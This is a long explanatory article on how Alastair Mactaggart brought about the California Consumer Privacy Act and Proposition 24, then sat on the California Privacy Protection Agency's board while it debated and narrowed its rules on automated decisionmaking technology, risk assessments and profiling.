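# Alastair Mactaggart and the California Privacy Protection Agency

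## How did a real-estate developer come to write a California privacy law?

Alastair Mactaggart is a San Francisco real-estate developer who paid for the campaign that led to the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the first broad consumer privacy law in any US state. He later wrote Proposition 24, the 2020 measure that amended the CCPA, and in 2022 he joined the board of the agency that Proposition 24 created. The board interprets the law, so he could argue about its meaning as a member, while sponsors usually have to do so from outside, in comment letters or in court.

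The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy, writes and enforces the detailed rules under the CCPA and is governed by a five-member board, according to its *About CalPrivacy*. Its most disputed rules concern automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal information to make a decision about a person or to replace human judgment in making one. If a lender's software turns an applicant's payment history into a score, and the lender refuses everyone below a cutoff, the software is ADMT because the score decides the loan. If a loan officer looks at the score and then makes up her own mind, it is less clear whether the software counts as ADMT. Mactaggart came to believe that the agency's draft ADMT rules went beyond privacy, and so beyond what voters had authorised.

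The CCPA began as a ballot initiative. In California a citizen can draft a statute, collect signatures and put the text to a statewide vote without the legislature's consent. An initiative for the 2018 ballot needed 365,880 valid signatures, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the previous election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. Organisers had 180 days to collect them. Legislators find it hard to undo a law made this way, which was a major reason for Mactaggart's success in 2018.

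### From a party conversation to a ballot measure

Mactaggart moved to San Francisco in 1996 and developed condominiums, self-storage units and apartments, work unrelated to privacy law. At a party, he asked a Google engineer whether people should worry about privacy. He told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that he had expected the kind of reassurance a pilot gives a nervous flyer. In the version in Gizmodo's *California Has 48 Hours to Pass This Privacy Bill or Else*, the engineer instead told him that people would be "really freaked out" if they knew how much Google knew about them.

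Mactaggart had stepped back from full-time development in 2013 and was looking for a project. He discussed climate change, nuclear weapons and education reform with Rick Arney, a neighbour who worked in finance. According to American Banker's *Bankroller of California privacy law warns opponents will gut it*, those problems seemed too difficult or already had experts working on them. Data privacy seemed more achievable. In 2016 they brought in Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer who had been a CIA analyst and had then worked for the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives. She became president of their campaign committee, Californians for Consumer Privacy.

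Accounts differ on who wrote the measure. In his *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019) to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Mactaggart described 18 months of research from January 2016, after which "I began drafting the actual bill". The IAPP credited Ross with most of the work on the initial language. In Jezebel's *How a Woman Disappears From the History Books*, Mactaggart said that Ross was a paid employee working on his idea. The group also hired a lawyer to help with the drafting and a technologist, Ashkan Soltani, to edit the second version. Mactaggart conceived the 2018 measure, financed it and negotiated its final form, but several people wrote it.

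He and Ross filed a first version in September 2017. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which takes comments on proposed California initiatives, then passed on suggestions that so impressed Mactaggart that he and Ross filed a second version in October. It would have let a consumer ask a business what categories of information it had collected about her and to whom it had sold or disclosed them, and the business would have had 45 days to answer. She could also have told the business, through a link on its homepage, to stop selling her information, and it could not then have charged her more or given her worse service. The measure would have covered companies that had more than $50 million in annual revenue, sold the information of at least 100,000 people or devices a year, or made half their revenue from such sales.

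Mactaggart deliberately chose an opt-out design. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, often requires companies to ask for consent before they process personal information. Mactaggart told the senators that this was a false choice, since most people would click "I agree" for Google or Facebook but might refuse a start-up they had never heard of, which would protect the giants from competition. He preferred to let companies collect and use information, but give people a way to stop its sale.

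The provision that alarmed business most was the private right of action, which would have let consumers sue for $1,000 per violation without proving any harm. Leigh Freund, who led the NAI, a trade group for online advertising companies, calculated for the IAPP that a breach of 100,000 records could cost a company $100 million. Justin Brookman of Consumers Union, the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports and an early backer of the initiative, replied that other statutes already carried very high penalties, and that in practice these had always been applied with some proportionality because the US Constitution limits excessive fines. His reply is stronger on the largest sums than on the risk to a small firm, which would have to pay lawyers before a judge considered whether the penalty was excessive.

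### Money on both sides

Estimates of what Mactaggart spent range from $3 million to nearly $3.5 million and do not all cover the same thing. Ballotpedia counted contributions to the campaign committee up to 28 June 2018. By that count, he gave $3 million ($2.7 million in cash and the rest in services) of the $3.05 million raised. The next largest donor gave $49,000. Swift (2018), in *Real estate mogul champions California privacy measure as tech battle brews*, reported that he spent $3.3 million of his own money over the six months to 5 June. CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018) put his spending at nearly $3.5 million. Money that never passed through the committee may explain the difference. About $1 million went to signature-gathering firms.

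The state Chamber of Commerce sponsored the opposition fund, the Committee to Protect California Jobs. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave it $200,000, and Amazon and Microsoft gave almost as much. Political consultants warned Mactaggart that the fund might spend $100 million against him. But by 28 June it had raised only $2.15 million and spent $1.28 million, less than half of what his committee had spent.

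Timing was part of the reason. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In April Facebook said it would stop funding the opposition. Evan Low, who represented Silicon Valley in the State Assembly, told CapRadio that the industry had split. Some companies were ready to fight, he said, while others hoped for a compromise or had decided the issue didn't concern them.

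### How the threat of a vote produced a statute

Mactaggart's bargaining power came from a fairly new rule that lets proponents withdraw an initiative at any time before the Secretary of State certifies it for the ballot. For the November 2018 election, the deadline was 28 June. Mactaggart could therefore offer to withdraw his initiative in return for a law, even after his campaign had gathered enough signatures.

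In May the campaign submitted about 629,000 signatures. By then Mactaggart had been in contact with several legislators, chiefly Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assemblymember Ed Chau. Hertzberg started from the text of the initiative and asked interested parties what they would change, what they could accept and what would make them reject a deal. Mactaggart did not want to bargain with many technology companies, so he dealt only with the legislature. Lawmakers sent him proposed language, and he and his lawyer marked what they would accept.

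The lawmakers also had a bill to hand. Chau's Assembly Bill 375, an earlier privacy proposal, had passed the Assembly in 2017 and then stalled in the Senate, under pressure from technology companies according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*. The last week went as follows, in the record that LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) keeps:

- On 21 June senators took the bill off the inactive file and amended it.
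- On 25 June they amended it again. The same day, the initiative became eligible for the ballot.
- On 28 June the Senate passed the bill 36 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 73 to 0. Governor Jerry Brown signed it that day.

The votes on the bill were unanimous, but there was some reluctance in the Assembly. Under its rules, the Assembly could not have taken up the amended bill until 30 June, two days too late. It voted to suspend those rules, with 22 members opposed.

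Neither side had to rely on the other's word. Mactaggart had said publicly that he would withdraw the initiative only if the bill passed first. Under the last section of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), the act would take effect only if he withdrew the initiative, identified by number. The California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) records that he withdrew it the day the bill passed.

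Legislators who had let a privacy bill die in 2017 passed a stronger one nine months later, largely because a law passed by voters would have been harder for them to amend. Under the state constitution, the legislature needs voters' approval to amend a statute that voters have passed, unless the statute itself allows another way. Mactaggart's measure let the legislature amend it with a 70 percent vote in both houses. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* noted at the time that an ordinary statute can be amended by a simple majority. Hannah-Beth Jackson, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the situation "a Hobson's choice" and said that legislators would be helpless if the initiative passed. Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor who had advised on the initiative, said that the promise of later clean-up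 amendments let members vote yes while saying that the law needed fixing. That promise also appealed to companies that expected to lobby over the amendments.

### What the deal gained and gave up

From January 2020, the CCPA gave Californians the right to know what information a business held about them, to have the business delete what it had collected from them, and to opt out of the sale of their information. A business could not sell the information of anyone it knew to be under 16 without permission, which had to come from a parent if the child was under 13 and from the child otherwise. With some exceptions, businesses also had to offer people who used these rights the same service and prices as everyone else.

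The law went further than the initiative. It added a right to have personal information deleted. It also let consumers obtain the specific pieces of information a company held, whereas the initiative had covered only categories of information. The revenue threshold fell from $50 million to $25 million, so the law covered more companies.

Mactaggart's largest concession was to give up most of the right to sue, though he kept most of the rest of his measure. Under AB 375, individuals could sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 per incident or their actual losses, whichever was higher. Before seeking the fixed sums, they had to give the business 30 days to fix the problem, and the Attorney General could stop the suit. Only the Attorney General could act on other violations, and a company that fixed the violation within 30 days of a warning escaped liability. Mactaggart told the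 IAPP that nearly everyone he had met from industry said they could accept most of the measure but hated the right to sue.

Other changes drew less notice. The initiative had treated the sharing of data for another company's commercial purposes as a sale, even when no money changed hands. AB 375 covered only transfers for "monetary or other valuable consideration". Consumers would learn the categories of companies that received their data, but not the names. A business could charge someone who opted out a different price if the difference was reasonably related to the value of the data.

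### The case against the deal

Ross did not want to withdraw the initiative. The campaign's bylaws let a majority of the three decide, and Mactaggart and Arney outvoted her in a heated call in late June. They still needed her signature because she was one of the two official proponents, and she gave it reluctantly. She had lost provisions she cared about, above all the wider definition of a sale, which mattered to her because she thought most companies share data rather than sell it. She also worried about what would come next. She told the IAPP that during the talks "we had the hammer of the initiative", but the campaign had now given up that leverage and the lobbyists were still there.

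Privacy groups were divided over the compromise. Consumer Watchdog backed it, noting that a statute would be easier to adjust. Consumers Union's *California approves online privacy law* (2018) welcomed the new rights but objected to higher prices for people who opted out and to the 30-day grace period. Media Alliance called the bill a "rushed sellout deal". In the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Statement*, Nicole Ozer wrote that the law "utterly fails" to provide the protection the public had demanded. (Ozer joined Mactaggart on the agency's board in December 2025.) The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gave the most detailed critique. It wanted companies to obtain consent before collecting or selling data, and individuals to be able to sue over any violation, because a public enforcer may lack money or have other priorities.

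Mactaggart answered that a guaranteed law was better than an election he might lose. He told the IAPP that he was not "heartbroken" about the right to sue, because he saw lawsuits as one enforcement tool among others and because the state would no longer have to prove that a violation had injured anyone. Removing that requirement makes the Attorney General's cases easier to win, but it doesn't address EFF's concern that the Attorney General might not bring them.

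He was weaker still on prices. Before the deal, he told the IAPP that without a rule against price discrimination, big companies would "certainly coerce" people into letting them sell their data. Afterwards, he told senators that the statute had "clarified" the point, although it allowed some of the price differences that his initiative would have banned.

Mactaggart had a better defense against the charge of haste. He had told state officials in February that he had a quarter of the signatures he needed, and "nothing stopped anyone from talking to us" between then and June, he told American Banker. Hertzberg and Hoofnagle both confirmed that the negotiations had gone on for far longer than the final week. But the compromise itself was public for less than a week before the vote, and groups outside the talks had little chance to change it. Mactaggart himself had told the IAPP that spring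 that he had been warned not to let lawmakers pass a bill two hours before the deadline with amendments he had not had time to understand.

He accepted that Ross might be right about the lobbyists. In early August more than 30 industry groups wrote to a state senator asking for immediate and significant changes. Later that month the legislature passed a first round of amendments, which Mactaggart said left the law substantially as he had agreed to it. He thought a public outcry would stop any attempt to gut it. He told American Banker that if lawmakers weakened the law before 2020 anyway, he was open to putting another initiative on the ballot.

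## Why did he go back to the voters, and what powers did Proposition 24 give the agency?

Mactaggart announced a second initiative in September 2019, before the CCPA had taken effect. He told Courthouse News he had realised early that year that industry saw the law "just as a speed bump", and that the law would need "some kind of backstop". Lawmakers had proposed more than a dozen bills to amend the CCPA in the legislative session that had just ended, and fewer than half passed both houses, according to AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA Has A New, Tougher*. In an open letter, Mactaggart wrote that advertising and technology lobbyists had "explicitly prioritized weakening the CCPA".

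The lobbyists had achieved little, since none of the bills that reached the governor would have changed the law broadly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law*. Mactaggart's case for a second measure therefore rested on what might happen in later years. The legislature can reopen an ordinary statute every session, so he expected opponents with "basically unlimited resources" to win eventually, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

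This time Mactaggart wanted a public vote instead of a bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that the 2018 deal had won "a beachhead", but he now wanted "a new high-water mark that can't be undone". Hertzberg, who had helped negotiate that deal, agreed there was no reason to negotiate again. Ross, Mactaggart's former partner, opposed the new measure and said the initiative process had "gone too far".

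The measure only just reached the ballot. In May 2020 the campaign submitted 930,983 signatures, of which 623,212 had to be valid. The counties had until 26 June to check a sample, but the deadline to qualify was 25 June. The campaign sued the Secretary of State, and a judge ordered the counties to finish by then. The measure qualified on 24 June.

### Amendments in one direction

The legislature can amend Proposition 24 by a simple majority with the governor's signature, while the 2018 initiative would have required 70 percent. Section 25 of the measure, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (Mactaggart, 2019), requires any amendment to be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this Act". Section 3 gives that purpose as to "further protect consumers' rights, including the constitutional right of privacy".

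Section 25 also covers every statute that the measure "amended or reenacted", even where the wording stayed the same. The measure restated many sections of the CCPA that the legislature had written in 2018, so the voters' approval protected those too. It cancelled any conflicting law passed after 1 January 2020, so industry gained nothing by rushing a bill through before the election.

Besides listing rights, Section 3 sets out the principle that amendments must not weaken consumer privacy, but should also give "attention to the impact on business and innovation". The Bakersfield Californian's editorial board complained that this was too vague to mean anything. The test has been easy to apply to minor bills. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3286 (Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection)* (2024) concluded that a set of technical changes would probably meet it because they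 made the law more efficient to administer. A bill that strengthened one right and weakened another would be much harder to judge.

Section 25 restricts the legislature, while the agency's regulations must stay within the powers the statute gives the agency.

### What the measure created

The governor appoints the chair and one other member of the agency's five-member board, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members are supposed to have expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. They are paid $100 for each day they work, adjusted for the cost of living, and can serve up to eight years in a row. The statute bars them from taking instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them can remove them at any time, which may make some members less independent than the text suggests.

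The measure gave the agency $5 million for its first fiscal year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. The Attorney General had been spending about $4.5 million a year to enforce the CCPA, according to *California's Proposition 24*, an analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research and advocacy group.

The agency can investigate a business after a sworn complaint or on its own initiative, and can demand records and conduct audits. If it finds probable cause, it holds a formal hearing, after which it can order the business to stop and fine it up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum is $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved the information of someone the business knew to be under 16. Businesses lost their automatic 30 days to fix a violation, though the agency can still choose to give them time. The Attorney General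 can still sue, and the agency must pause its own case if the Attorney General asks.

The agency also took over the Attorney General's power to write regulations. The measure lists 22 subjects for regulation, with a deadline of 1 July 2022, and also lets the agency adopt other regulations "as necessary to further the purposes of this title". The board can let its chair or executive director act for it between meetings, except on rulemaking. Every rule therefore needs a majority of a small board, so one member who objects to a draft can have real influence.

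### The two instructions behind the later dispute

The later dispute was about two of the 22 subjects, which the measure numbered as Civil Code section 1798.185(a)(15) and (a)(16).

Paragraph (15) requires the agency to write rules for businesses whose use of personal information "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy or security". These businesses must conduct an annual cybersecurity audit and regularly send the agency a risk assessment. The assessment must weigh the benefits of the processing, including benefits to the business and the public, against the risks to the consumer. The stated goal is "restricting or prohibiting" the processing if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits.

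Paragraph (16) requires the agency to write rules on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of ADMT, "including profiling". A business answering an access request must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that person. A loan applicant, for example, could ask how a lender's scoring software works and what the likely outcome is for her application.

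The paragraph numbers have since changed. AB 3286, the 2024 bill that the Senate committee reviewed, let the agency adjust the law's dollar amounts for inflation without writing a regulation each time. The old paragraph (5), which had required those regulations, was removed, and the later paragraphs moved up by one. The current text, which appears in *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has risk assessments in (a)(14) and ADMT in (a)(15).

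Neither version defines ADMT, but the statute defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal information" that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as work performance, health, interests or movements. It also lets the agency refine that definition. Software that predicts which of a shop's customers like running is profiling them, even if the prediction doesn't affect anyone's job or loan. Paragraph (16) doesn't make clear whether "including profiling" covers the shop's software or only profiling that leads to a decision.

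Paragraph (16) also does not specify which decisions matter. According to AdExchanger's summary, when Mactaggart launched the measure, he promised more transparency about automated decisions and profiling, "particularly related to employment, housing, credit and politics". The measure has separate sections on the rights to delete information, correct it and stop its sale, but none on opting out of ADMT, so that right depends on the rules the agency writes.

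The statute doesn't define "significant risk" either. The agency must consider the size and complexity of the business and the nature and scope of its processing when assessing risks to security, but the statute lists no factors for risks to privacy. It also describes the risk assessment inconsistently. The business must weigh the benefits of the processing against risks to "the rights of the consumer", but the goal is to stop the processing when the risks to "privacy" outweigh the benefits. Rights could include protection from discrimination, which is not obviously a matter of privacy.

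### The campaign

Mactaggart gave $6.50 million of the $6.55 million that the Yes campaign raised, by Ballotpedia's count. About two-thirds of the campaign's spending went toward collecting signatures. The two opposing committees reported $34,440 in contributions.

The large technology companies stayed out of the Proposition 24 campaign. Mactaggart had expected this because they were facing antitrust cases and could not risk being seen spending money against privacy. The San Francisco Chronicle's editorial board instead concluded that the companies would have spent tens of millions of dollars against the measure if it threatened them. Either explanation could account for their absence, so it is weak evidence about how strict the measure was.

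Consumer Watchdog, Common Sense Media, the California NAACP and several unions supported the measure. So did Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who chaired the campaign's board of advisers. The opponents included the ACLU of California, the Consumer Federation of California, Color of Change and the League of Women Voters of California. Some business groups also opposed it, and Mehra's *Proposition 24* lists the California Republican Party among the opponents.

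The privacy groups mainly objected that people would have to pay for privacy. The League said that Proposition 24 would exempt loyalty and rewards programmes from the CCPA's limits on charging more to people who opted out. Tracy Rosenberg of Media Alliance called the measure "a privacy poll tax". According to Courthouse News, ACLU attorneys Jacob Snow and Chris Conley told voters that an opt-out system put the burden on individuals, and that working families and marginalised communities could not bear it.

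Opponents also objected to how the measure treated workers. From January 2021, employees would have been able to learn what sensitive information their employers held about them. The text of Proposition 24 postponed that right until January 2023. In the official argument against the measure, opponents also said that Mactaggart had accepted input from technology companies while rejecting almost every suggestion from 11 privacy and consumer groups.

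Mactaggart told those who wanted more that the measure set a "privacy floor". In the official argument in favour, which Celine Mactaggart signed, the campaign suggested that the legislature could later add opt-in consent and give individuals more power to hold violators accountable. Proposition 24 allows these changes but doesn't require them, and an attempt to widen the right to sue had failed in the legislature the year before. Alastair Mactaggart told people who feared the effect on business that the measure was "not a burn-down-the-whole-world law".

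Proposition 24 defends advertising-funded services in its findings, as long as people can limit how companies use their information. Yang argued that some businesses could not survive if they had to offer their services free to everyone. EPIC disagreed with this kind of argument because advertisers can match an advertisement to the page it appears on without tracking the reader.

EPIC itself took no position on the measure, and neither did EFF, which called it "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards". EPIC thought the new agency would be "a major step forward", and it valued the limit on amendments that would weaken the law. It criticised the payment provisions, the narrower definition of biometric information and the lack of a right to sue over anything other than data breaches. It also thought paragraph (16) would create the first right in the United States to opt out of automated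 decisions, though it worried that companies could withhold the logic of their systems as a trade secret.

EPIC was unusual in paying much attention to automated decisions. Neither the official ballot summary nor the main arguments for and against in the voter guide mentioned them. Voters who wanted to know what the agency could do about ADMT had to find one paragraph in a 52-page measure, so it is hard to infer much about what they intended beyond what the text allows.

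The measure passed with 56.23 percent of the vote, 9,384,625 to 7,305,431. Every Bay Area county supported it except San Francisco, Mactaggart's own city, where it was narrowly behind in the count the day after the election.

### From sponsor to regulator

In 2022 Attorney General Rob Bonta appointed Mactaggart to the board seat that Angela Sierra, a former official at the state Department of Justice, had held since the board began. MediaPost's *Advocate Mactaggart Joins California Privacy Enforcement Board* quotes him as saying, "There are real threats out there". The threats he named were businesses that did not take privacy seriously enough and a federal bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, that would have overridden most of California's law. MediaPost noted that the bill was in some ways stricter than California's law.

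Mactaggart joined a board that was still building its staff. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2022), the board's members in December 2022 were Mactaggart, Lydia de la Torre, Vinhcent Le and the chair, Jennifer Urban. The fifth member, Chris Thompson, was leaving to run the office of the mayor of Los Angeles. Mactaggart told Thompson he would count on his help the next time there was "a threat from out east" to Californians' privacy. The executive director was Ashkan Soltani, who had helped edit the 2018 initiative. The agency was still finishing its first major set of rules, five months after the deadline for final rules.

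By the following autumn Mactaggart had to defend his independence. *'I'm Not in Tech's Pocket'* (2023), a Bloomberg Law profile of him as a regulator, quoted him in its headline and reported that he had spent more than $9 million on the two initiatives.

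## How far did the final rules move towards his position?

In March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to approve draft rules on risk assessments and ADMT. Mactaggart, who thought the draft went beyond privacy, voted against it. The rules the agency adopted in July 2025 were much narrower and met most of his specific requests. But they still regulate automated decisions, a subject he had asked the board to leave out.

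### The vote of November 2024

After the March vote, staff prepared an economic analysis, which California requires before an agency can begin formal rulemaking on rules this costly. On 8 November 2024 the board voted 4–1 to begin the rulemaking, with Mactaggart opposed.

Under the draft, software counted as automated decisionmaking technology if it processed personal information and made a decision, replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that the software's output was a key factor in the decision. Mactaggart told the board that this described how people had used computers for 30 or 40 years (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024).

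He took one example from the draft, which said that a spreadsheet was not artificial intelligence (AI) but that a spreadsheet running a regression analysis was. (A regression estimates how one quantity depends on others.) He said that a chain store using Excel's Solver function to choose its opening hours would therefore have to write a risk assessment, even though Solver dated from 1990.

The example probably overstated the draft's reach. A business had duties for software that met the definition only if it used the software in one of the listed ways. One of these was to make a "significant decision", meaning a decision about a matter such as a person's job, loan, housing, education or health care. Setting opening hours could qualify only if it counted as a decision about someone's "access to" essential goods. But the draft did include the words "access to", and Mactaggart asked whether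 an airline ticket or a dating app was essential. He wanted the board to delete those words and cover only cases where a business had turned someone down.

He also said that people would be able to opt out of contextual advertisements, which privacy advocates usually prefer because they match the page a person is reading rather than her past behaviour. By his count, the draft covered about 75 percent of the economy, and he thought that letting people opt out of advertisements on that scale would "break the internet". Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, replied that the rules would not apply to some of the examples given that day.

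Mactaggart asked the board to send out the rest of the package without Articles 10 and 11, on risk assessments and ADMT. The other members mostly defended the timing of the vote rather than the text. Vinhcent Le, who had helped develop the draft, agreed that it should be narrower but wanted formal comments first. Laird warned that changing the text before formal rulemaking would mean redoing the economic analysis and sending it back to the state Department of Finance, which had 60 to 90 days to review it. Once formal rulemaking began, the agency would only have to update a shorter form.

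Business groups wanted the board to wait for the legislature. Drew Liebert, a board member who had worked at the legislature for 20 years, said legislators handled thousands of bills and could not give these questions the same attention. He voted yes but reserved the right to vote no on the final rules. Mactaggart said he had been hearing for a year that changes would come later, "and nothing really gets changed".

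The vote made Mactaggart look more isolated than he was. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reported that some members had already signalled they wanted looser rules.

### An attempt to pause the rules

The agency took comments from 22 November 2024 to 19 February 2025 and received 630 submissions, with 1,664 pages of written comments. According to the April 2025 transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), about 430 came from a consumer letter-writing campaign that supported the ADMT draft. About 165 came from industry and 13 from civil society groups, one of them on behalf of 56 labour and consumer organisations. Most commenters supported the draft, but industry sent many detailed legal objections.

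At the board meeting on 4 April, Mactaggart said those objections showed that "we'll be sued repeatedly and by many parties". Several concerned compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things, and the draft required them to write risk assessments and to notify people before using ADMT on them. Other commenters argued that the agency had exceeded its powers under the statute. Mactaggart added that the rules would be "a complete gift" to people who wanted a federal law to override California's.

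Mactaggart moved that staff write a public report on the legal risks and that the agency pause the rules in the meantime. Jennifer Urban, the chair, answered that the agency's lawyers had considered these risks from the beginning. Laird said the lawyers had given the board confidential advice on the risks several times. Jeffrey Worthe, a board member who had seconded the November motion, suggested that the board narrow the text first, then assess any remaining risk. Mactaggart agreed to put off his motion while the board went through the staff's options.

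### The new definition

Staff offered three definitions of ADMT. The broadest, which civil society groups had asked for, would have covered software that merely assisted a human decision. The narrowest, which many businesses wanted, would have covered only significant decisions made without human oversight. The board chose a middle option, based on European guidance and Colorado's privacy rules, that excluded software if a qualified person was really involved in the decision.

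In November Mactaggart had asked the board not to make businesses offer an opt-out when a person took a material part in the decision. The middle option went further. Laird told him that involving such a person would exempt a business from the ADMT rules entirely, so it would not have to give notice or explain its software either. Mactaggart preferred Colorado's wording, based on whether a person gave the data "meaningful consideration", but staff thought this too vague for California's rulemaking law.

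Urban opposed limiting the rules to "solely" automated decisions. She described a health insurer whose software lined up claims for denial, and a doctor who approved 60,000 denials in a month. Mactaggart agreed that the rules had to cover that doctor. He said he had left "solely" out of Proposition 24 to avoid such a loophole, but now wished he had kept it in because the draft went so far.

The adopted rules define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decisionmaking. Software substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must:

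- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Under the March 2024 draft, the software that scores applications for the loan officer was ADMT if the score was a key factor in her decision. Under the final rules, it is ADMT if she follows its recommendation without looking further, but not if she understands the score, weighs it with the rest of the file and is free to disagree with it. The case is less clear if she understands the score and has the authority to override it but almost never does. It then depends on whether she really analyses each application, which an applicant would struggle to find out.

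Most lenders' decisions may also fall outside the rules because the CCPA exempts information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Laird said that law covered almost all the information used for credit cards and bank accounts. The definition is likely to matter more in hiring. An employer is using ADMT if its software rejects job applicants automatically, but may not be if a recruiter properly reviews each application.

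### Advertising, profiling and AI

The March 2024 draft also covered some uses of software that did not lead to a significant decision, such as profiling people for behavioural advertising, even by a business they already dealt with. For example, an online shop would have had to let customers opt out of advertisements based on their purchases there.

In April the staff recommended removing this provision, and all four members present agreed. Le had raised the possibility in November, and Urban brought it up that April before the staff reached it in their presentation. Mactaggart admitted that he had once supported the provision. He said he had confused it with a rule on cross-context behavioural advertising, which uses information about a person's activity on other companies' sites and services. The CCPA already lets people opt out of such advertising.

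Contextual advertisements caused more argument. Urban and the agency's lawyers told Mactaggart that the draft expressly excluded these advertisements. He replied that the definition of a significant decision could still cover them, because a company that showed a hospital's advertisement to one person and not to another might have denied the second person an opportunity. Urban thought he was misreading the draft. Worthe suggested adding clarifying words even if the lawyers thought them unnecessary, and staff agreed to state that advertising was not a significant decision.

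The board also agreed to remove "access to", "insurance", "criminal justice" and "essential goods or services" from the definition of a significant decision. Mactaggart also wanted to remove the assignment of work. He cited a company's comment that California had 660 million work assignments the year before, and said the agency couldn't use a privacy law to decide which driver got the nearest delivery. Liebert wanted to know more about how removing it would affect workers. Urban mentioned gig workers who had lost access to a platform without being told why. At Mactaggart's suggestion, staff agreed to look at separate treatment for employees and gig workers.

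The board asked for more examples before deciding on the profiling of workers, students and people in public places. Mactaggart thought employees should know about monitoring, but that letting them opt out of key cards or speed monitors in trucks would be impractical. The final rules don't give people a right to opt out of such profiling on its own, but they require a risk assessment when a business infers things such as workers' or students' ability or performance by systematically observing them. The provision on public places became narrower, covering inferences from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or place of worship.

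The draft would also have let people opt out of having their information used to train ADMT. The opt-out would have applied if the software was capable of certain uses, even if the business never used it that way. Worthe compared this to giving someone a speeding ticket for owning a fast car. The final rules dropped the opt-out but still require a risk assessment from businesses that intend to train software for significant decisions or for certain other uses, such as facial recognition.

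Urban proposed removing the references to AI, and Worthe was her strongest supporter. He had argued that voters in 2020 could hardly have meant to regulate something most of them knew little about. Urban was more worried about how to define the term. She had recently heard a computer scientist say that a regression on a spreadsheet was AI, which was close to the example Mactaggart had used in November. The final rules don't mention AI, but they still cover AI systems that meet the definition of ADMT.

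### The cost estimates

In 2024 the agency estimated that the whole package would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Mactaggart attributed $1.4 billion of that to the ADMT rules. A speaker for the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce put the continuing cost at $1 billion a year for ten years. Economists commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce thought the agency's figure was billions of dollars too low, and Mactaggart complained that it left out companies in other states.

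The longer-term forecasts were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. One member said at the April meeting that the estimated effect on the state's annual output ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion. Urban had argued in November that the $3.5 billion estimate was close to the maximum, because the board was likely to narrow the rules. The agency lowered its estimate after the board narrowed them.

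### Adoption

Staff brought a revised text to the board on 1 May 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that the text drew on both the public comments and the board's instructions from April. On 24 July all five members voted to adopt the final version. Tom Kemp, the executive director, told them that day that California would still set "the gold standard" (California Privacy Protection Agency, July transcript, 2025).

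Mactaggart's yes vote is easy to reconcile with his earlier objections, because since November the board had accepted his main requests on human involvement, "access to" and advertising. But he also voted for risk assessments that many businesses had opposed, and for an opt-out from some automated decisions.

### How much was his doing?

Mactaggart influenced some of the wording. Staff agreed to the statement on advertising after he pressed them on it for much of the morning, and several deletions matched what he had asked for in November. In April, Worthe credited him with doing most of the board's questioning of the draft.

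It is hard to know whether the rules would have stayed broad without Mactaggart. He had made many of the same arguments in November 2024 and lost the vote 4–1. By April 2025 the agency also had hundreds of pages of legal objections from industry, and companies had asked for most of the same changes. The agency could revise the text without restarting the process.

The board had changed too. Le had left, and Brandie Nonnecke, who had worked on the governor's AI policy, had joined but was absent when the April meeting began. National Law Review's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) reported that Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, had announced his resignation at the November meeting. But Worthe, Liebert and Urban had all voted to advance the draft in November and supported major cuts to it in April, so new members cannot explain most of the board's change of position.

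Politicians also put pressure on the agency. A group of state legislators wrote to it that it had no authority to regulate AI. In late April Governor Gavin Newsom sent a letter urging it to stay within its mandate and warning about the cost to California's technology industry. His letter may have helped to keep the rules narrow, but the board had already agreed on the main cuts.

Mactaggart probably had the most influence on how the board narrowed the rules, while the comments and the political pressure made the board more willing to narrow them.

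### Objections from both sides

EPIC and labour groups said the revisions gutted the rules. Their strongest argument concerns software that influences a decision without making it. A manager may rely heavily on a score when choosing whom to dismiss. Under the final definition, if the manager's review is real, the employee has no right to opt out or learn how the score works. The agency replied in April that the legislature could regulate such software itself. Laird noted that several pending bills used the broader definition, and said the agency's narrower one would not conflict with them.

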